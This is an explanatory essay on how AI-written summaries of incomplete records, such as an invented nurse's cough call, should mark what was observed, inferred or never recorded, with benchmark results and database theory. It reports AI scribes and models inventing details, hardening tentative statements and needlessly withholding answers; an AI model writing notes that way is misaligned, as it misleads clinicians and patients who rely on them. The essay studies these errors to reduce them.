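# How AI summaries of incomplete records should mark what was observed, inferred and not recorded

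## What do "observed", "inferred" and "unrecorded" mean in a summary?

Language models now draft summaries of medical consultations, meetings and telephone calls, often from incomplete records. A recording may start late or cut out, or a clinician may do something without describing it aloud. When the record lacks a detail that a reader would expect, a summary can omit it, note that it is missing, or supply a likely value. Researchers mostly discuss supplied values as hallucinations, a term that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses for plausible falsehoods. But a supplied value may well be true, and readers still can't distinguish it from a value somebody stated.

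The record is whatever source material the summarizer received. A claim is *observed* if the record contains it, and *inferred* if the record doesn't contain it but someone can conclude it from the record, with more or less certainty. A matter is *unrecorded* if the record doesn't address it. A *mark* is any wording, label, field value or symbol that shows the reader which of these applies.

### The cough call

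The cough call, an invented telephone consultation, illustrates all three terms. A caller tells a nurse about a three-day cough, says there is no fever, and mentions taking lisinopril. The nurse advises a chest X-ray. The recording stops there, and nobody can tell from it whether the conversation continued.

| Content | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The cough, its three days, the lisinopril, the advice to have an X-ray | Observed | The caller or the nurse said it |
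| No fever | Observed, as an explicit negative | The caller said there was none |
| High blood pressure as the reason for the lisinopril | Inferred | It is a usual reason, but the caller gave none |
| Lisinopril as a possible cause of the cough | Inferred | Cough is a known side effect, but neither speaker made the link |
| Dose, allergies, examination findings, whether the X-ray took place | Unrecorded | The recording contains nothing on them |

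Both inferences are sensible, but either could be wrong. According to the NHS's *Lisinopril* page, doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, but also after a recent heart attack, for kidney problems caused by diabetes and, with other medicines, for heart failure. The same page lists a persistent dry cough as a common side effect. *Antihypertensives associated adverse events*, a review of blood pressure drugs, reports that lisinopril and related drugs cause this cough in 5% to 35% of patients, starting anywhere from days to several months after treatment begins. The caller did not say whether the cough was dry or when the tablets started, and a cold would explain three days of coughing just as well.

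Here is a summary that fills the gaps:

> Patient with hypertension on lisinopril 10 mg daily. Three-day history of dry cough, no fever. No known allergies. Chest clear on examination. Cough due to lisinopril. Chest X-ray performed.

A doctor who reads this note a week later will believe that somebody listened to the caller's chest, which nobody can do by telephone. The doctor will also believe that somebody asked about allergies, that an X-ray exists, and that the cause of the cough is settled. The wording doesn't distinguish "no fever", which the caller said, from "no known allergies", which nobody said.

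A more cautious summary passes over the gaps in silence:

> Patient reports three days of cough and no fever. Takes lisinopril. Nurse advised chest X-ray.

Every statement here matches the recording, but the doctor can still draw conclusions that the recording doesn't support, because the note reads like an account of a whole consultation. The doctor may think the nurse ended the call with the X-ray advice and gave no warning about when to seek urgent help. A doctor used to seeing allergies in notes may also conclude that the caller has none. How much a reader can infer from an omission depends on the conventions of the record.

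The gaps can also be marked:

> Caller reports three days of cough and no fever, and takes lisinopril. Nurse advised a chest X-ray. Inferred, not said: the lisinopril is probably for high blood pressure, and it can cause cough. The recording stops after the advice and does not cover dose, allergies, any examination or whether the X-ray took place.

The doctor now knows to ask about allergies and to find out whether the X-ray happened. This summary is longer, at 53 words compared with 15 for the silent summary, but there are shorter ways of marking than full sentences.

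### Where a claim comes from, and whether it is true

A claim labeled "observed" can still be false, because the label describes only where the claim came from. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, which sells AI note-writing software to hospitals, includes a patient who has been on a medication for about two years, "Prozac I think?", and a moment later corrects this to Lexapro. If the recording had stopped between those two remarks, "takes Prozac" would have been observed but false. The cough call could contain similar errors. The caller may have misread the box, and "no fever" may be based on a thermometer reading or a hand on the forehead. Writing "reports no fever" at least shows that the claim came from the caller.

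An inference remains an inference however probable it is. The NHS notes that lisinopril is available only on prescription, so a doctor almost certainly prescribed it to this caller, although people do sometimes take a spouse's tablets. Even an inference this likely should keep its label, because it depends on the observations beneath it. If the caller named the wrong drug, the inferences about the prescription, the high blood pressure and the side effect all lose their support, and a doctor who has read them as three separate facts has no way of knowing that.

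Abridge grades support more finely, on a five-step scale: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned, and contradiction. If a conversation covers continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, "diabetes" is a reasonable inference even if nobody uses the word. An inference is reasonable when other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would draw the conclusion with confidence, and questionable when other readings are plausible too. "Inferred" covers both. The finer scale helps in deciding whether to include an inference in the note, though the company concedes that clinicians will not always agree on where a case falls.

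Outside medicine, the stakes are usually lower and the inferences looser. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) introduced the term "circumstantial inference" for statements that a conversation's context makes plausible but that have no direct evidence in it. In one example, Greg and Betsy argue by text message about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, called Johnny "their son". This was probably right. In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, though Peyton could just as well be a wife or husband. Ferracane and colleagues think such guesses can be acceptable in everyday chat, since people leave out what they both already know. They add that inferring diabetes from a talk about blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family tie.

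How inferences are classified has a large effect on measured hallucination rates. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Chiranthan (2026) evaluated AI-written clinical notes under two standards. The mean hallucination rate was 35% when anything absent from the transcript counted as hallucination, and 9% when clinically sound inference counted as supported. Chiranthan concludes that the literal standard penalizes valid reasoning. That seems fair, but a reader of the note still cannot tell which statements the patient made and which the software inferred. Classifying inferences separately avoids treating them as either facts or fabrications.

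A detail that the record doesn't state counts as inferred if something in the record supports it, and as unrecorded if one could only guess it. The call gives neither the reason for the lisinopril nor the dose. The name of the drug is evidence for high blood pressure, but nothing the caller said favours 10 mg over 20. Knowing which doses are common allows a guess about patients in general, not a conclusion about this caller. "Unrecorded" also doesn't mean untrue, since the caller does take some dose. Bahamonde (2026), writing as a physician in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, makes the related point that unverified is not the same as false.

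### Four errors that are easy to confuse

Real notes contain examples of all four. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that turn a consultation into a draft clinical note. They then searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. AI models proposed possible errors, a panel of models tried to refute each one, and 618 findings remained. Two clinicians independently reviewed samples of these findings. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld 12 of 12.

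*Gap-filling* is stating something unrecorded as if the record supported it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, the scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In the cough call, "10 mg", "dry" and "chest clear" are gap-filling. "Hypertension" and "due to lisinopril" are too, by the strict definition, because the note presents conclusions as though they were part of the call.

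Some evaluators would be more lenient here. *One note in three* has a companion paper on AI graders, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), whose grading instructions define fabricated content as anything that is missing from the transcript and can't reasonably be inferred from context. A grader following those instructions might well accept "hypertension" but should reject "10 mg".

*Strengthening* restates something in the record more firmly. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded an ECG, a heart tracing, as performed in clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. In another case, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. A claim can also become firmer when its source changes. During one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the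 note had a physical examination section describing the rash. "Chest X-ray performed" in the cough call is strengthening, since the nurse did advise an X-ray, but it also asserts something unrecorded, so the two errors overlap. Strengthening can be harder to catch, because a checker who looks for any mention of an X-ray in the transcript will find one and may accept the claim, whereas a search for "10 mg" will find nothing.

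*Omission* is the opposite case, in which the summary leaves out something the record contains. In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but not the diagnosis. In another, the patient answered the allergy question, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. The silent summary of the cough call doesn't omit allergies in this sense, because the call doesn't mention them either. It does arguably omit that the recording breaks off, which anyone who listened to it would know.

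The remaining error is turning silence into a negative, such as writing "no known allergies" when nobody asked about allergies. This is a kind of gap-filling, but it deserves separate treatment because readers can't distinguish the result from an explicit negative, which clinicians act on. Fox and colleagues found notes with denials of symptoms that nobody had asked about, or with advice that nobody had given. They separately count notes that reverse what the patient said, such as one that recorded swelling as denied when the patient had reported inflamed knees. Invented denials are harder to check than reversals because no sentence in the transcript contradicts them.

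Medical software already distinguishes "no known allergies" from "not asked". In FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, an empty list can carry a code for why it is empty, such as "no known" or "not asked", according to SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?*. In Oracle's system, "no known allergies" has its own code and the absence of any entry means "not asked", according to the company's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*. A summarizer that writes "no allergies" in both cases loses this distinction.

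### Terms for what the models do

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Most current ones work token by token, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. The model takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

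$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to make the texts in its training data as probable as possible. When the model summarizes a call, the transcript is part of the text it continues from, so what the caller said affects the result. But a dose often follows the word "lisinopril" in clinical notes, and no separate step checks whether anyone mentioned one. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than to the word-by-word method itself, and argue that they would arise even if the training data were free of errors. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

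A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model. In the standard design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as the answer a person preferred. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, assuming that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The reward model therefore learns what people chose, which is at best a stand-in for accuracy. If the people comparing summaries of the cough call preferred the one that looked most complete, the summary with the invented dose would get a high score.

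*Twin Worlds* (2026) describes abstention as a model explicitly declining to give an answer that would go beyond its knowledge or the available evidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts three kinds of reply as abstention: "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out what is wrong with the question. It does not count a direct answer without such caveats. In a summary, abstention usually concerns a single claim. For example, a summary can state "The recording does not cover the dose" and still report the rest. Leaving out the dose without comment is not abstention, because it doesn't tell the reader about the gap.

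A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. A model can express confidence as a number or through its wording. Readers of a summary see the wording, which is a poor guide to accuracy. The models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without any hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but the unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged answers. The models were answering questions rather than writing summaries, so these figures may not apply to summaries.

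Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in a summary. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) contrasts it with factuality, which is correctness about the world. A summary can have either one without the other. A summary that says "takes Prozac", written from a recording that ended before the patient's correction, is faithful but wrong. The summary that filled in the dose of lisinopril as 10 mg a day is unfaithful even if the caller does take that dose.

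## What may a summarizer infer from a record, and from its silence?

The cough call contains nothing about allergies. One doctor reading the transcript might conclude that the caller has none, while another might conclude that it's unknown whether the caller has any. Database researchers have argued about the same problem since the 1970s, because a program that answers questions from stored facts has to give some answer even when it has no relevant entry.

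A fact missing from a record counts as unknown under the *open-world* rule and as false under the *closed-world* rule. Under the *local closed-world* rule, it counts as false on topics where somebody has declared the record complete, and as unknown on all other topics.

### How the rules work

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, explained the closed-world rule with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry links Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a passenger can conclude that the flight doesn't connect them. The rule also saves storage, because in most databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. In another of Reiter's examples, a database of four teachers and three students lists the four pairs who work together. Under the open-world rule, it cannot answer "Who does not teach student B?" unless somebody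 also enters the eight pairs who don't work together. Under the closed-world rule, those eight can be inferred from their absence.

The closed-world rule provides no way to mark a fact as unknown. If nobody knows whether a teacher has a certain student, the blank entry still counts as "no". Reiter thought that assuming complete knowledge was justified in most applications. It isn't justified for a recorded telephone call, because callers and nurses don't try to mention everything that is true.

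Reiter also showed that the closed-world rule can produce contradictions. Suppose the nurse in the cough call had said, "It's either a virus or your tablets." The recording doesn't establish that a virus is the cause, so the rule treats that claim as false. It rules out the tablets for the same reason, and the two conclusions together contradict the nurse. Few people would misread the sentence this way, but a form with a separate yes/no box for each diagnosis could easily lead to this error.

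The open-world rule has the opposite weakness, because it leaves even absurd claims open. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases (large collections of machine-readable facts), gives the example of one with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Under the rule, it still has to answer "maybe" when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. A list of everything the cough call leaves unknown would never end and would include irrelevant details such as the caller's shoe size, so somebody has to choose which gaps are worth mentioning in the summary.

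*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a compromise called the partial completeness assumption, which holds that if a knowledge base gives at least one value for a property, it gives them all. Readers of medical notes probably assume this all the time. "Takes lisinopril" looks like a complete list of the caller's medicines, although the caller mentioned one and nobody asked about others. According to the survey, the problem with the assumption is that it applies uniformly and offers no way to specify which parts of the data are complete.

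Under the local closed-world rule, a program may treat an unrecorded fact as false only where it knows its information is complete. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for a software robot that ran Unix commands. One of these commands lists every file in a directory, so after running it the program could treat any file not on the list as absent from that directory. To look up a fact, the program first searched its main database and returned "true" or "false" if it found an entry. If it found none, it searched a second database of topics on which its information was complete. It returned "false" if the fact fell under one of those topics and "unknown" if it didn't. The program could also lose complete information. When the robot compressed a file, the file's new length was unknown, so the program could no longer treat its information on file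 lengths in that directory as complete.

Suppose the cough call included one more exchange, in which the nurse asks "Is that everything you take?" and the caller says yes. The topic of medicines is now closed, at least as far as the caller's word goes, and the rules give these answers:

| Question | Open world | Closed world | Local closed world, medicines complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the caller take lisinopril? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
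| Does the caller have a fever? | No | No | No |
| Does the caller take aspirin? | Unknown | No | No |
| Is the caller allergic to penicillin? | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The fever row is the same throughout because the caller denied having a fever. For the aspirin row, a summarizer can write "no other medicines reported" and cite the exchange that justifies this. The list will be out of date once someone prescribes the caller an antibiotic. Without such an exchange, or a form that required an entry, a summarizer has no good reason to assume that a conversation covered a topic completely.

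### How much silence proves

These rules only allow "yes", "no" and "unknown", whereas a doctor may want to know how likely something is. Bayes' rule gives an answer. Let $p$ be the probability that an event happened, before anyone looks at the record, and let $d$ be the probability that the record would mention the event if it had happened. Assume that the record never mentions an event that didn't happen. If the record is silent, then

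$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

The numerator covers events that happened but went unmentioned. The denominator also includes cases in which nothing happened, where the record always contains no mention of the event.

Suppose a complication affects 10% of patients after an operation, and surgeons note it 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the complication, and surgeons note it for 95 of them. The notes for the other 5 don't mention it, and neither do the notes for the 900 patients who had no complication. Someone who reads all 905 of those notes as "no complication" will be wrong about 5 of them. So if a patient's notes don't mention the complication, the probability that the patient had it falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

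Suppose that 20% of patients smoke and that doctors record this for 40% of smokers. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 smoke, and the notes for 120 of them don't mention it. If the notes for the 800 non-smokers don't mention smoking either, 920 patients have no record of whether they smoke. A summarizer that labeled all of these patients non-smokers would be wrong about 13% of them.

Silence multiplies the odds of the event by $1-d$. If the record could not have mentioned the event, $d$ is zero and silence changes nothing. This is true of the chest X-ray in the cough call, because the recording stops before anyone could have taken it. Silence about drug allergies is only slightly more informative. If 10% of callers have one and 5% of those would mention it unprompted, silence lowers the probability from 10% to about 9.5%. For silence to lower a 10% probability below 1%, the record would have to mention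 the event in at least 91% of the cases where it occurred.

The assumption that records never mention events that didn't happen can fail when AI software writes the notes. Suppose a program wrongly enters the surgical complication for 18 (2%) of the 900 patients who didn't have it. Silence is almost exactly as strong evidence as before, but a mention is much weaker evidence, because only 95 of the 113 notes that mention the complication (84%) are right.

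Historians call this kind of reasoning the argument from silence, and the usual objection is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the earliest known use of that phrase to 1895, when a geologist credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. He reasoned that if the sea had once covered the country to the height some geologists supposed, it would have left traces in countless places, and he dismissed the few they could point to.

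Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the slogan is false if the person reasoning isn't already certain of the hypothesis, the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person takes into account everything else they know. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Stephens adds that somebody must have looked. If nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports isn't even slight evidence that it has none. Likewise, the lack of allergies in the record of the cough call is hardly evidence that the patient has none, because the nurse never asked.

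Stephens's argument shows only which way silence should move an opinion, not how far. Brewer cites Elliott Sober and Efraim Wallach, who hold that silence is strong evidence only where a trace was highly likely. By that test, a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence of extinction. Scientists found no coelacanths, a kind of fish, in rocks later than the Cretaceous and concluded that they had died out then, but somebody caught a live one in 1938.

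Brewer thinks this view leaves out the research that an inference from absence can prompt. Some geologists date the start of plate tectonics by the absence of certain rocks before a given period, although few traces of any kind survive from so long ago. Brewer thinks they are right to do this because it leads others to investigate whether the rocks would have survived. That is a good reason to adopt a research hypothesis but a poor reason to write "no allergies" in a note, because the next reader may rely on it to prescribe a drug rather than investigate. A note can prompt the same kind of investigation by suggesting that somebody ask about allergies.

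It is harder to say where $d$ should come from. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* builds on Sanford Goldberg's idea of "epistemic coverage". Roughly, a source covers a topic well if, for most claims on that topic, people who rely on the source will have evidence of the claim if it is true. This is close to a high $d$ for a whole topic, and the local closed-world rule treats that coverage as perfect. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports the scholar Lange's view that there are no good general rules here, except perhaps expertise with the evidence, so people have to judge each case individually. That seems right for medical notes, since a lung clinic will record smoking far more reliably than a surgeon removing a mole. A model can check a single transcript to see whether anyone raised a topic, but the transcript doesn't show how thorough the clinic usually is, so somebody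 has to supply that information.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models use such information when they have it. It presented each of 320 short generated scenarios under all three rules, for a total of 960 questions. Only the stated rule changed between versions of a scenario.

In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the scenario doesn't mention approval. The claim that Service F may go live is therefore unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. It is also false in the local closed-world version, because the prompt lists permission to go live among the complete topics.

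The correct answer depends on the rule in 192 of the scenarios, and the facts alone settle it in the other 128. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore report two main scores. Overall accuracy covers all 960 questions, while core switch accuracy covers only those 192 scenarios and gives credit only when a model answers all three versions of a scenario correctly. A program that reads every absence in the same way scores 70% overall but zero on core switch accuracy.

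Here are the results for the six models, in percent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns cover only questions where the local closed-world rule applies and the fact is missing.

| Model | Overall | Core switch | Complete topics (should be "false") | Other topics (should be "unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
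| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models made no errors on topics that should stay open, but on complete topics they kept answering "unknown" although the prompt explained that absence meant "false". Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made errors on both kinds of topic. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, which suggests that the questions were sound.

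The same error affected decisions in a second test, where the models had to approve a request, deny it, or ask for more information. Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where they already had grounds to deny, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. When the list of complete topics shrank during a conversation but still covered the question, Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of cases and Mistral Small in 79%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

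Another test used two sources, one complete on certain topics and the other partial. This is closer to real summarizing, where software may combine a transcript with a patient's chart. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been cautious with a single source, treated claims as false because an incomplete source didn't mention them in 30% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium never did this, but they still failed to conclude that a claim was false when a complete source omitted it in 14% and 29% of cases, respectively.

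In the cough call, the common error would be to write "other medicines not recorded" even though the nurse asked whether lisinopril was everything and the caller said yes. The doctor would then ask a question the caller had already answered. That is clearly the less serious error, because it wastes a little time, whereas an invented answer about medicines could lead to a dangerous prescription.

ClosureBench measures how well models follow a given rule, without testing whether they can choose one themselves. Its scenarios come from templates, and its prompts state which topics are complete, information that transcripts almost never include. None of the six models tested is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

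### What happens when "missing" means "normal"

Doctors use risk scores that add up points for a patient's findings. Each score needs a value for every input, but notes often lack some of these values. According to *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), the standard test of how well models calculate these scores is MedCalc-Bench, which treats an input that the note doesn't mention as absent or normal. This applies the closed-world rule to documents that nobody has declared complete.

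Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, measured the effect on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators, including the HEART score for chest pain and the CURB-65 score for pneumonia. A model wrote each note from a fact sheet and left out any input the sheet marked as undocumented. Inputs had a 30% chance of being marked this way. Zúñiga then resampled the cases so that half of the notes didn't contain enough information to determine the patient's risk category.

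In the proposed method, a language model reads the note and labels each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code then computes every score that is still possible. If all of these fall in the same risk category, the code returns that category. Otherwise it queries a simulated clinician, but only about inputs that could change the category. On HEART, for example, 0 to 3 points is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. If the documented inputs total 2 points and the only unknown is troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 points, the final score could be anything from 2 to 4, so the code queries the clinician about troponin. If the documented inputs total 0 points instead, the score can't exceed 2 and no query is needed.

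Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others: asking about every missing input, treating missing inputs as normal, and having a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, handle the whole case as an agent. In every method except the last, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes. The results below are for a clinician who always answered correctly.

| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Risk category too low |
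|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

Treating missing inputs as normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a risk category. In 40% of cases, it also gave an answer before there was enough information to determine the category. About half the questions in the ask-everything method could not have changed the result, so most of the benefit came from identifying which missing inputs mattered.

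Accuracy can be misleading, as the results with an unreliable clinician, who sometimes couldn't answer or answered wrongly, show. Treating missing as normal now had the highest accuracy, 88.0% against 87.0% for the method that asked only useful questions, because Vera Zúñiga counted declining to answer as an error and treating missing as normal rarely led to questions or to declining. But it still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the method that asked only useful questions.

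Vera Zúñiga deliberately made half of the notes inconclusive, so the 8.5% does not estimate how often this would happen in a hospital. The notes were also synthetic, and cleaner than real ones. A second analysis used 584 published case reports about real patients. Only 52% contained enough information to settle the risk category. The share ranged from 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding blood clots in the lungs, to 13% for HEART. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports overall, but for only 22% on HEART. Doctors write case reports to describe an interesting patient, not to fill in a score, so ordinary emergency notes may more often contain the needed information.

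If the doctor in the cough call suspected pneumonia and wanted a CURB-65 score, they would need the caller's blood urea, which can't be measured by telephone. Counting the missing value as normal would make the caller look healthier only because nobody had taken blood. Vera Zúñiga's method also keeps the list of unknowns short, because a summary needs to include only those that could change the reader's next decision, such as allergies when the doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic. The labels "present", "absent" and "unknown" can also be used to mark a summary, as a later section discusses.

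### Staying within the record or going beyond it

The best argument for having a summarizer infer nothing is that readers can usually draw an inference from an observation, but usually can't recover the observation from the inference. A doctor who reads "takes lisinopril" can think of high blood pressure, but one who reads "hypertension" can't tell whether the caller mentioned it or the summarizer inferred it. The doctor may also be better able than the summarizer to draw the conclusion, because the doctor may have the caller's chart, which might show that the lisinopril is for heart failure.

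This works for readers who know as much as the summarizer. The caller's daughter may not know that lisinopril can cause a cough, and even a doctor may miss the connection at the end of a long day. People ask for summaries partly because they want somebody to work out what the material means, and a list of accurate statements may leave most of that work to them.

A deeper objection is that staying within a record also means staying within the view of whoever made it. In *Venus in Two Acts*, Hartman (2008) writes about two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792, a jury acquitted the captain, John Kimber, of murdering them. The trial records contain almost nothing about one of the girls except that the crew called her Venus and that she was ill. Slave traders, ships' officers and lawyers produced nearly all the surviving documents about such lives. In Hartman's view, a historian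 who only repeats these documents also repeats the violence in them.

Hartman responds with a method called critical fabulation. The writer starts from archival research, rearranges the events, tells them from competing points of view, and uses the subjunctive to imagine what might have happened. Hartman pictures the two girls as friends, one comforting the other, who is dying. The passage is full of "could have", so readers can tell that it doesn't come from the trial records.

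Hartman's essay does not fully support having summarizers reconstruct missing events. It defends imagining in full view of the reader, while making plain that the real story is lost. Hartman withdraws the scene she imagined, admitting that it was a way to console herself, and leaves the girls as they appear in the records. Her method requires what she calls narrative restraint, "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". She even worries that the essay makes one more demand on Venus by requiring Venus's life to be instructive.

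Each approach produces a different summary of the cough call. A strict one would report only what the caller and the nurse said, and add that the recording ends there. That is enough for a doctor who knows the drug. A summary that allowed some synthesis could add one sentence:

> Not discussed in the call: lisinopril can cause a cough.

The addition is a general fact about the drug, and it doesn't claim that the tablets caused this cough. It helps the daughter, reminds the doctor, and shows both of them that the idea came from the summarizer. It would be hard to justify leaving it out. A reconstruction would go further:

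> The nurse may then have asked about allergies, and probably explained when to seek urgent help.

The sentence describes what nurses generally do and contains no information about this call. Both of its claims are hedged, so neither is strictly false, but a doctor in a hurry might remember the sentence as advice the caller received. Someone copying the note might also drop the "may" and the "probably", which would make it false, or at least unsupported. Even a good guess is of little use to a doctor who can phone the caller and ask. The next section covers how often such guesses are right.

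Hartman can't ask Venus anything, and another document is unlikely to turn up, so she has to either imagine something or leave a blank. This seems to be the main difference between her case and the doctor's. A summary should point out a gap that somebody can still fill, so that they do. If nobody can fill it, reconstruction is easier to justify, provided that readers can see where it starts. A family historian with half of a grandmother's letter is closer to Hartman's position than to the doctor's, and a summary could reasonably put "she may have written this from the hospital" beside the grandmother's own words.

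## How often do models fill gaps, and are their guesses right?

Researchers usually measure gap-filling by removing part of some complete material, so they know what is missing. In these experiments, models fill most gaps unless told not to, and one sentence of instruction can almost stop them. Their guesses usually sound plausible, but they are wrong far more often than they sound implausible.

### Three-part questions with part of the answer missing

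In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot in which models acted as advisers and answered questions from a short piece of reference material. Every question had three parts, and the material often covered only one or two. For example, somebody asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material includes the facts that they must pay and that family members have the same right to NHS care as the main visa holder, but not what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude, without support from the material, that healthcare is free for the whole family.

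Mohammadi wrote five such questions, about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, and prepared six versions of the material for each. Three versions each covered a single part of the question, one covered the first and second parts, one covered the first and third, and one covered all three. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered parts. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times. They then did this again with a one-sentence instruction added to the prompt, to answer only from the material and point out any part of the question it didn't cover.

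Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part separately. On a covered part, a model could answer correctly, with or without adding an unsupported claim, or needlessly withhold the answer. On an uncovered part, it could either withhold an answer or make an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety or policy grounds had their own category. Hedged guesses counted as unsupported claims, as did additions that happened to be true.

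| Outcome | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added on a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Refusal, any part | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

A one-sentence instruction was enough to make both models hold back, so Mohammadi interprets the 71% and 90% figures as what models do when they receive reference material without being told how to use it. The instruction also made Llama withhold some answers that the material contained.

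The rates depend heavily on the questions. Without the instruction, Haiku filled 40% of the gaps in a question about the rights of a student's family, but 97% in one about software that applies for jobs. The 95% interval for its overall rate is 55% to 86%. Single runs can also mislead. In earlier tests with the models' randomness set to zero, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

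Under Mohammadi's scoring, a model also withholds properly if it says nothing about a gap. The 0% means that Haiku made no unsupported claims about the uncovered parts, though it may not have pointed out every gap. The silent summary of the cough call would score as well as the marked one.

This was a pilot by one person, who wrote the cases and grading rules and checked the judge by hand. It tested two small models on answering questions, not writing summaries. That difference matters because a request for a summary usually doesn't name the missing detail, as a question does. But many clinical notes follow a template, and one with headings for medicines, allergies and examination is close to a three-part question. The results probably carry over better to templated notes than to a free-form paragraph.

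### Claims that get firmer

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts, and most of the remaining errors were claims stronger than the material supported. According to the material, "many job sites prohibit bots", but a model asked whether the sites allow them answered "No". Models also presented a test score that most programmes require as the score needed, and a requirement for a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract, as a requirement for explicit consent. The 2% and 8% in the table probably understate the problem, because a stronger judge model checking the same answers found added claims on 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

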